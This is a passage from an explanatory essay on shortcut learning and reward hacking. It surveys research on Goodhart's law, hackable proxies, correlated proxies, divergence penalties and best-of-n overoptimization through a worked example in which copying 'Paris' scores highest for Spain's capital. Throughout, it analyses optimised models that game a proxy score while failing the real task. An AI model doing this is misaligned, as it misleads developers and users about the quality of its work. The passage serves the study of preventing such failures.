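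A model that does well on HANS may still rely on surface cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. Without nouns, it is often unclear what a sentence is about, so some of this accuracy probably came from other cues in the wording or from having seen the pairs in training. Some of it may be legitimate, though, because the remaining words can show that two sentences conflict.

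### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Models can also pick up on a sentence's grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models link these patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech, to subject areas. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

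They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 statements of fact, using one pattern for each kind of fact. Every statement linking a place to its country, for example, followed the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then changed the words, the pattern or both. The largest instruction-tuned model completed this share of the statements correctly:

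| Wording | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites made no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, so the model's output depended little on what the statement asserted. But accuracy collapsed with random words, so the pattern alone was not enough, contrary to the Paris illustration.

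Shaib and colleagues also made the statements deliberately vague to avoid giving away the subject, so the grammatical pattern was often the best clue to which fact the researchers wanted. The experiment therefore shows that models will use a grammatical pattern when training makes it informative, but not that they prefer patterns to meaning.

Shaib and colleagues report similar drops in models they did not train themselves. On a set of sentiment questions reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% for patterns from the same domain and 36% for patterns from outside it. But they sorted the patterns by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close rewording, so the sorting probably explains part of the drop. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these questions, and they did not test reasoning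 models.

### Games and mazes

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes agents trained in CoinRun, a simple video game where an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze also kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

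Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line by its colour, not its shape. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made either choice wrong. Behaviour in these games was consistent across ten training runs, whereas the behaviour of the 100 BERTs varied, so the learner's bias must have been stronger in the games.

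When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. In the mazes, they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner still works fairly well if the cheese is always close to it.

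### When the surface feature wins

A surface feature is most likely to win when few training cases separate it from the intended one. What matters seems to be the number of such cases and not their share of the data, which is what the researchers who ranked the 37 features found when they added counterexamples. Ordinary text contains a great many lists in which every item has a different answer, and these separate copying an earlier answer from giving the right one. It contains far fewer lists that include a country without a capital. A model is therefore more likely to learn "write a short place name" by mistake than "write the same name again". (Contrast among the examples in a prompt can help for the same reason, as Malu and colleagues' mixed prompts did.)

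Training examples that separate the surface feature from the intended one help less if another shortcut also explains them, as negation does for about half of the exceptions in MNLI. They also help less if the surface feature still nearly works, as it did when the cheese stayed close to its corner in the maze.

A model can learn the surface feature despite many separating cases if that feature is much more available than the intended one. In the 37-feature experiment, the researchers added a whole third combination to the training data, leaving only one missing. For example, they added Spanish prose with the same label as English prose, so that only English code was missing. The model handled the missing combination correctly for 69% of pairs. It consistently failed when the surface feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 in log-odds, and most of these failures involved intended features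 such as lying.

Training also favours surface features when a model represents the intended feature poorly. This may be why BERT kept failing on passive sentences, and why harmfulness competed better with other features in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the small one. The evidence for premise 4 is therefore stronger for small models than for large ones.

Models also rely on surface features more often when nothing specifies which feature matters. An instruction helped in the 37-feature experiment and when GPT-3 was given ambiguous examples. A list such as "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Spain:" has no instruction, but a user can add one by asking for capital cities.

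## Which correlated proxies can be exploited

A copied answer establishes premise 5, that some continuations score high on similarity but are wrong. It doesn't show what makes a proxy exploitable or how common the problem is. Most of the theory on these questions comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it is the probability the model gives to each continuation of each prompt.

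### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in statistics tends to break down when people start using it as a means of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** The proxy is the target plus some noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise. The answers most similar to the examples are then right less often than their scores suggest.
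- **Extremal:** Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship no longer holds. A similarity of 0.99 may go with a right answer while a similarity of 1.00 means a copy.
- **Causal:** Someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the target. Putting a wrong answer into the examples' format makes it more similar but no less wrong.
- **Adversarial:** Another agent with different goals takes advantage of the proxy. Freelancers who know that a website ranks proposals by similarity to the job post can copy the post's phrases.

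Only some forms of Goodhart's law are proxy exploitation, in which optimizing the proxy lowers the target below where it started. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the regressional form, with normally distributed noise, choosing a higher score still raises the expected target, but by less than one would predict from the score alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, since one can discount high scores using Bayes' rule. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

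The causal form may waste effort without making outputs worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a learned scoring model may reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. The target falls below its starting point only if selection favours outputs worse than those the system produced before, as it does when it favours copies.

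### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the target.

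"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable with respect to the owner's reward, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2).

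Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room. This is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen, 2 against 1, even though they are worth less, 2.5 against 3.

These proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy omits the kitchen. If the robot cleans the attic with 60% probability and never cleans any other room, it scores 0.6 on the proxy and its work is worth 0.6. If it cleans the attic with 50% probability and always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.5 but its work is worth 1.5. The less valuable behavior now scores higher, so the proxy is hackable.

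Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so J₁ and J₂ are both linear in these visit counts. If two linear functions increase in different directions, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls. The result also holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. A language model gives every token some probability, so the theorem applies to the extent that training could produce any such set of probabilities.

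With a finite list of policies, safe proxies that differ from the target do exist, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition as a correction to the earlier result, and recovers the result for stochastic policies from a more general theory. The condition fails, for example, for three policies that answer "Madrid" 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and "Paris" otherwise. Any reward that distinguishes them either rises or falls steadily along the line, so a proxy must rank them exactly as the target does or in reverse.

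Hackability is a very strict test, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts policies with a low proxy score and a high target value, even if training would never find them. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that optimization produces does good or harm. Cosine similarity is hackable, but so is almost every proxy that works well in practice, so a useful theory has to establish how far a proxy can be trusted.

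### The angle between proxy and target

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats each reward function as a direction in the space of visit counts and measures the difference between a proxy and a target by the angle between them. This angle compares two ways of scoring, not two texts. An angle of zero means that the proxy and the target rank all policies identically.

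The question about Spain illustrates how exploitation happens on this account. Suppose it has only three possible answers, with the same similarities as before: "Madrid" (0.99), "a sunny country" (0.60) and a copied "Paris" (1.00).

A policy starts by giving each answer a probability of one third, then changes in whatever direction raises its expected similarity fastest. At first this moves probability from "a sunny country" to "Madrid" and "Paris" almost equally, and accuracy rises from 33% to 49%. Once "a sunny country" has a probability of zero, the only way left to raise expected similarity is to move probability from "Madrid" to "Paris", so accuracy falls to 0%.

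Karwowski and colleagues explain the general case in the same way. The possible policies form a flat-sided shape. If the angle between proxy and target is less than 90 degrees (here it is 61), raising the proxy from a point inside the shape also raises the target. When the optimization path hits a side, it has to turn, and after each turn the target may start to fall. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely.

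In simulated environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Imperfect proxies therefore often cause a decline, but they did not in most of these experiments.

The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer knows that the angle is at most θ. Optimization should stop as soon as

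(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy's direction, which is also the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. Below this rate, at least one target within the angle θ would be falling. In the Spanish example, the proxy rises by 0.32 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.007 on the second, so the rule stops at 49% accuracy for any θ above about 1.3 degrees.

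In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops when any possible target would fall, even though most would still be rising. The developer also needs a reliable upper limit, θ, on the angle, which requires some knowledge of the target. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee fails.

### Proxies that omit something

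*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that depend on only some of the things a person values. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The target is the sum of the four, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

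Suppose the four quantities start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Raising the first two can at first increase the total, up to 20 when all four equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising until the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero, by which point the total has fallen to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles at a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could give up a little of an omitted quantity and use the resources to raise a rewarded one. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a later, related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a limited evaluation must under-invest in the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

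Cosine similarity has much the same resource limit. The squares of a text's cosines with a full set of perpendicular axes always add up to 1. If a text has a similarity of 1 to an example, its cosine is therefore 0 with every axis perpendicular to that example, including any that would distinguish "Madrid" from "Paris".

Driving the omitted quantities to their lowest level is sometimes harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for conditions that guarantee harm. Their main condition, compactness, roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to an infeasible or undesirable state. If it holds, and some omitted quantity can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the target below any given level, whatever algorithm the system uses.

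Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because the omitted quantity may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. In Neth's example, the target is x + y and the proxy is x, where x and y cannot be negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Optimizing the proxy leads to x of about 4.25 and y = 0, so the target is also about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts with x = y = 3, where the target is 6, but a gain for someone who starts with x = y = 2, where it is 4.

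It is also too strong, because it excludes any target that has a lowest possible value. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, so the theorem does not cover it, even though optimizing similarity can reduce it.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Similarity to the examples plausibly meets the condition. The score omits any connection between the answer and the question, and answers without that connection would be right only by luck, which is worse than a competent model already does. Neth points out that the result covers only the long run and does not show how soon the damage begins.

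Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping the omitted quantities constant, or regularly changing the proxy to reward whatever currently matters most. Neth replies that a person who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. A more modest remedy is to stop optimizing when the target starts to fall, but this still requires detecting the fall.

### Correlation under a reference policy

The definition of reward hacking that best fits cosine similarity comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). They start from how designers usually choose proxies, by imagining ordinary behaviour and looking for something that correlates with success. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the target (r > 0) over the states and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy achieves less of the target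 than the reference policy did.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars are supposed to reduce everyone's commuting time. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. But cars optimized for average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

This definition avoids the main problems with hackability. It excludes rewards unrelated to the target, and it sets a clear threshold for failure. It also allows the proxy to be completely wrong about behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never produces.

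Suppose the reference policy in the Spanish example writes "Madrid" 70% of the time, "a sunny country" 29% and "Paris" 1%. The correlation between similarity and correctness is then 0.975, so similarity would look like an excellent proxy to a developer who checked samples from this policy. But the policy with the highest expected similarity always writes "Paris", which reduces accuracy from 70% to 0%.

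The correlation between two scores is the cosine of the angle between them, once each score is measured from its average. Weighting each answer by how often the reference policy writes it gives an angle of 13 degrees here. Weighting all three answers equally, as in the earlier calculation, gives 61 degrees. The check on samples gives the smaller angle because the reference policy rarely writes the copied answer, so that answer hardly counts.

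### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

A natural remedy is to penalize the new policy for departing from the reference policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues derived a penalty that comes with a guarantee. They measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence. For single answers, this is

χ² = Σ π(x)² / π_ref(x) − 1

where π(x) and π_ref(x) are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to answer x. Let ΔP be the change in the proxy's average and ΔT the change in the target's, each in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

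ΔT ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²) χ²))

A policy that always writes "Madrid" has a χ² of 0.43. The formula guarantees that accuracy rises by at least 23 percentage points, and the actual rise is 30. A policy that always writes "Paris" has a χ² of 99. The formula allows accuracy to fall by up to 71 points, and the actual fall is 70. A developer who subtracted the penalty would therefore prefer "Madrid", even though "Paris" has the higher similarity.

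The guarantee works because the correlation limits how large the proxy's errors can be on average under the reference policy. Large errors can therefore occur only on rare outputs, and χ² becomes large when a policy shifts towards those outputs. Chatbot developers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of π(x)/π_ref(x), which rises much more slowly. The KL divergence is 4.6 for a policy that always writes "Paris". If the reference policy wrote "Paris" once in a million times, the KL divergence would rise to 13.8, while χ² would rise to 999,999.

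Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the policies visit each state, not just how they act there, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

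They tested these penalties in five environments. In each one, the proxy correlated with the target under the reference policy, and optimizing it without a penalty made the target much worse. The table shows the target reward (higher is better) with each type of χ² penalty:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
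| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The evidence for penalizing visits rather than actions is fairly strong, since penalizing actions failed to improve on the reference policy in two tasks. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker for chatbots, where KL reached 16.81, only slightly below the 16.94 for χ². The chatbot's "target" was also a larger learned scoring model, not people's actual judgements. These results use the best penalty strength in each case. A developer who could not measure the target would have to guess that strength or work it out from an estimate of r.

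Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst target that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This leads to a different guarantee:

ΔT ≥ r ΔP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔP²)

The guaranteed improvement for always writing "Madrid" rises from 23 points to 27. In experiments in five environments, the newer method did better than the earlier one in the worst case. Neither guarantee covers outputs that the reference policy never produces, because the correlation doesn't include them, so the target score on those outputs could be arbitrarily bad.

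### Low error in training and large losses later

Developers often learn a proxy from data, for example by training a scoring model on people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. They then check its error on new answers from the same chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a scoring model with low error on these answers should meet their definition of a correlated proxy. Such a proxy can still be exploited, as in the Spanish example.

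The average error can be tiny in such a case. Suppose right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and a scoring model is perfect except on one wrong answer, which it scores at 2. If the chatbot gives that answer once in 10,000, the average error is 0.0002. A policy that maximizes the score gives that wrong answer every time. Its regret, the difference between the best possible target value and its own, is therefore 1, the largest possible.

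A low error limits the regret if the policy cannot change too much. If the new policy produces no output more than K times as often as the reference policy does, its average error is at most K times as large. The policy that scores highest on the proxy within this limit then falls short of the best policy within the same limit by at most 2K times the original error. With K = 10, this bound is 0.004. But always giving the wrong answer requires K = 10,000, which raises the bound to 4 and guarantees nothing, because the target only ranges from 0 to 1.

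In principle, a small enough error would rule out large regret for any reference policy that gives every possible output some probability, but this is little help for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, so some of them must have a probability of about one in 10⁹⁴ or less. No realistic test could show that the error is small enough to cover those texts.

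### Policies that training can reach

Most of these theorems concern the worst case, and training may never reach it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and target among all possible policies from the gap that an actual search encounters, which also depends on the search method and its budget. Skalse and colleagues also caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

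The harm a proxy does also depends on how strong the optimizer is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing its proxy unless an extremely large amount of information went into specifying that proxy. The paper also proves that a suitable proxy can improve on the current situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Some proxy errors do harm without being exploited. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad output that scores above the model's current average but below the best output can stall training, because the policy lingers near that bad output.

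The objection about reachability is weaker for similarity than for many other proxies. The exploit is to copy an earlier answer, which language models already do to some extent, so training would not have to discover a new behavior. However, an exploit that the reference policy often produces is easier to detect. If the model in the Spanish example copied "Paris" 20% of the time, wrote "a sunny country" another 20% and was right otherwise, the correlation between similarity and correctness would be 0.59 instead of 0.975. A rare exploit hardly lowers the correlation, but an optimizer must search longer or change the policy more to reach it.

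## How much selection it takes to break the correlation

Premise 6 is that selection is strong enough to find wrong continuations that score high. Best-of-n is the easiest kind of selection to analyse. A system draws n candidates from the reference policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no selection, and each additional candidate makes an extreme score more likely.

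### Ordinary noise

Take first a proxy P that equals the target T plus an error E, where T and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. A high score then comes partly from a good candidate and partly from a lucky error. Because E is independent of T, the covariance of T and P is just Var(T), while the variance of P is Var(T) + Var(E). For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line with a slope of covariance divided by variance:

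expected target at score p = p × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

If the target and the noise have equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected target value of 2. The expected target value always rises with the score, so noise of this kind (the regressional form of Goodhart's law) can't make selection harmful, however many candidates there are.

When scores are normally distributed, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises the expected target by less than the one before. The highest of n scores grows roughly as √(2 ln n). If the target T and the error E each have a standard deviation of 1, the expected target of the top-scoring candidate is 1.09 with 10 candidates, 1.77 with 100, 2.29 with 1,000 and 2.72 with 10,000. The first tenfold increase, from 1 candidate to 10, adds 1.09, and the fourth adds only 0.43.

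### Wrong answers with more variable scores

An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so it needs a different calculation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With two candidates, selection helps if right answers usually outscore wrong ones. With very many, the outcome depends on which group's scores are more spread out, because the highest score in a sample from a normal distribution rises with sample size at a rate proportional to the standard deviation.

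Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right answers have the higher average score (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If right answers score 1 point higher than wrong answers on average and have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 3,000 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, but only about 7 when it is 1.5. A developer would have to know the wrong answers' spread quite precisely to predict when selection starts to do harm.

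Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. They used several reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to score new ones. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When both are true, choosing the top-scoring answer from larger and larger pools first raises accuracy and then lowers it.

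They also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stops drawing candidates once n reaches the estimated n*. The rule raised accuracy on problems where further selection did harm, but not on the others. It would probably miss rare copies, which form a tiny third group at the top of the scale.

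### One copy in a thousand

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a plain copy of an example answer, with the highest possible similarity and no chance of being right. Best-of-n returns a copy whenever the list contains at least one, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The question about Spain shows how this affects accuracy. In this example, the reference policy writes "Madrid" 70% of the time, "a sunny country" 29.9% and a copied "Paris" 0.1%. The similarities of these answers are 0.99, 0.60 and 1.00, as before.

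| Candidates (n) | Expected target with normal noise only | Chance that the winner is a copy | Accuracy on the question about Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Accuracy peaks at 99.3% with six candidates, because six candidates almost always include "Madrid" and rarely include a copy. Proxy exploitation begins at 357 candidates, where accuracy drops below its starting value of 70%.

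The correlation between similarity and correctness is 0.997 here, compared with exactly 1 for a policy that never copies, so it again gives almost no warning. A developer who read 200 random answers would have an 82% chance of seeing no copies.

The reference policy's copying rate matters as much as the number of candidates. If 1 in 100 of its answers were a copy, accuracy would fall below 70% at 36 candidates. If one in five were a copy, a copy would be the more likely winner with only four candidates.

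*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a similar example with five possible outputs, where the highest-scoring one is bad and has a probability of 0.5%. As n grows, best-of-n first raises the average target value from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. With a second scoring rule, which overrates the most common output instead, the average target value falls from the start.

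For a designed proxy, premise 6 therefore depends largely on how many candidates the developer chooses to compare. It is much harder to assess for a learned objective, because nobody knows how many continuations a language model compares internally, if it compares any. A model that compared six might do better by pursuing similarity than by not pursuing it.

### Measuring selection in nats

Researchers often measure selection pressure by the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy always gives one answer, and the reference policy gave that answer half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference policy gave it once in 1,000 times, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Each additional nat means the answer was about 2.7 times less likely under the reference policy.

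For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. They give the example of two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the list hardly ever contains duplicates, as with long texts.

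In the Spanish example, the true divergence is 0.37 nats with 10 candidates, 0.67 with 100 and 3.8 with 1,000. Even a limit of one nat would allow about 180 candidates, and with that many, a copy would win about one time in six.

### Penalizing divergence

If a developer subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, the policy that strikes the best balance has a simple form, as Beirami and colleagues note:

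π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and larger differences between the factors.

This works very well for the question about Spain. With β = 0.05, "Madrid" gains a factor of about 2,400 over "a sunny country", while "Paris" gains a factor of only 1.2 over "Madrid". Accuracy rises to 99.8%, and copies do not overtake "Madrid" until β falls to about 0.0015. Best-of-n lacks this protection because it uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.4.

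But this protection depends on copies scoring only slightly higher than right answers. If right answers scored 0.70, wrong ones 0.60 and copies 1.00, no value of β would get accuracy above 85%, and β = 0.05 would lower it to 61%. Best-of-n results would stay the same, because the scores would rank in the same order. Real scores are probably closer to these, because a right answer's embedding will seldom point in almost the same direction as those of the examples.

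### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example.

The proof constructs a policy that nearly always behaves like the reference policy but occasionally gives an output whose score is far too high. If errors larger than t have probability 1/t², for example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. Raising their frequency to one in 100 adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.08 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above one million to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the error were normal with standard deviation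 1, the same increase would require at least 200 nats.

A policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence. Its average target value stays about the same, since nearly all its outputs are unchanged. The penalty doesn't rule out such policies, but training won't necessarily find them, because other policies also do well under the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that gradually weakening the penalty raises the expected target without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models overrated. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.026 and require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

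### The assumption that copying breaks

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and correctness is either 0 or 1, so the error, which is the difference between them, lies between −2 and 1 and cannot be heavy-tailed. The failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart* is impossible here, but strong selection for similarity still reduces accuracy on the question about Spain to zero.

The assumption that fails is independence. The error is −0.01 for "Madrid", 0.60 for "a sunny country" and 1.00 for the copied "Paris". In fact no right answer can have a positive error, because its target is 1 and no similarity exceeds 1. Anyone who knew that an answer's error was positive would know that the answer was wrong. Selecting for large errors therefore means selecting wrong answers, whereas under independence it would leave accuracy unchanged. (Accuracy also has an upper limit, so the reassuring theorem would not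 strictly apply anyway.)

Strong selection can break the correlation even when the error averages zero at every level of the target. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the target except when the target is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. As selection gets stronger, the candidates with the highest scores are almost all mediocre ones with large positive errors, so the expected target falls back to its value before selection.

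A bounded error does provide a weaker guarantee. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a standard inequality to show that the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2), where M is the width of the error's range. In the Spanish example M is 1.01, so guaranteeing a change below 0.1 requires limiting KL to about 0.02 nats. That limit would also rule out the best policy, always writing "Madrid", which takes 0.36 nats.

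### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how the target score rises and then falls in real language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the target score.

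With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the target followed two curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and β is not the strength of a penalty. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this form using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. With larger proxies, the decline came later and was gentler.

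Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same effect, so an equal number of nats does not mean equal selection pressure under the two methods. A KL penalty did not improve the target at any given divergence and acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

The decline is different from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. In *Lecture 9* of an online course on training language models, Lambert points out that an overoptimized model gets better at the proxy, even on new prompts, while getting worse at what its users want. Since the reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from dependence between error and target. Copying also breaks the assumption that the two are independent.

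Many developers now train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the target. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In its simplified model, the gain in the target is at most σ√(2K), where K is the divergence in nats and σ is the target's standard deviation. A second limit grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings little gain and risks making the target worse.

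Tests of the second limit used a target model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and as many as 8,192 candidates per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain for the smallest proxy closely fitted √(log M) (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data increases it by only about 40%. More comparisons would not improve a fixed formula such as cosine similarity, because a copy scores 1.00 whatever the data.

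### Recent remedies

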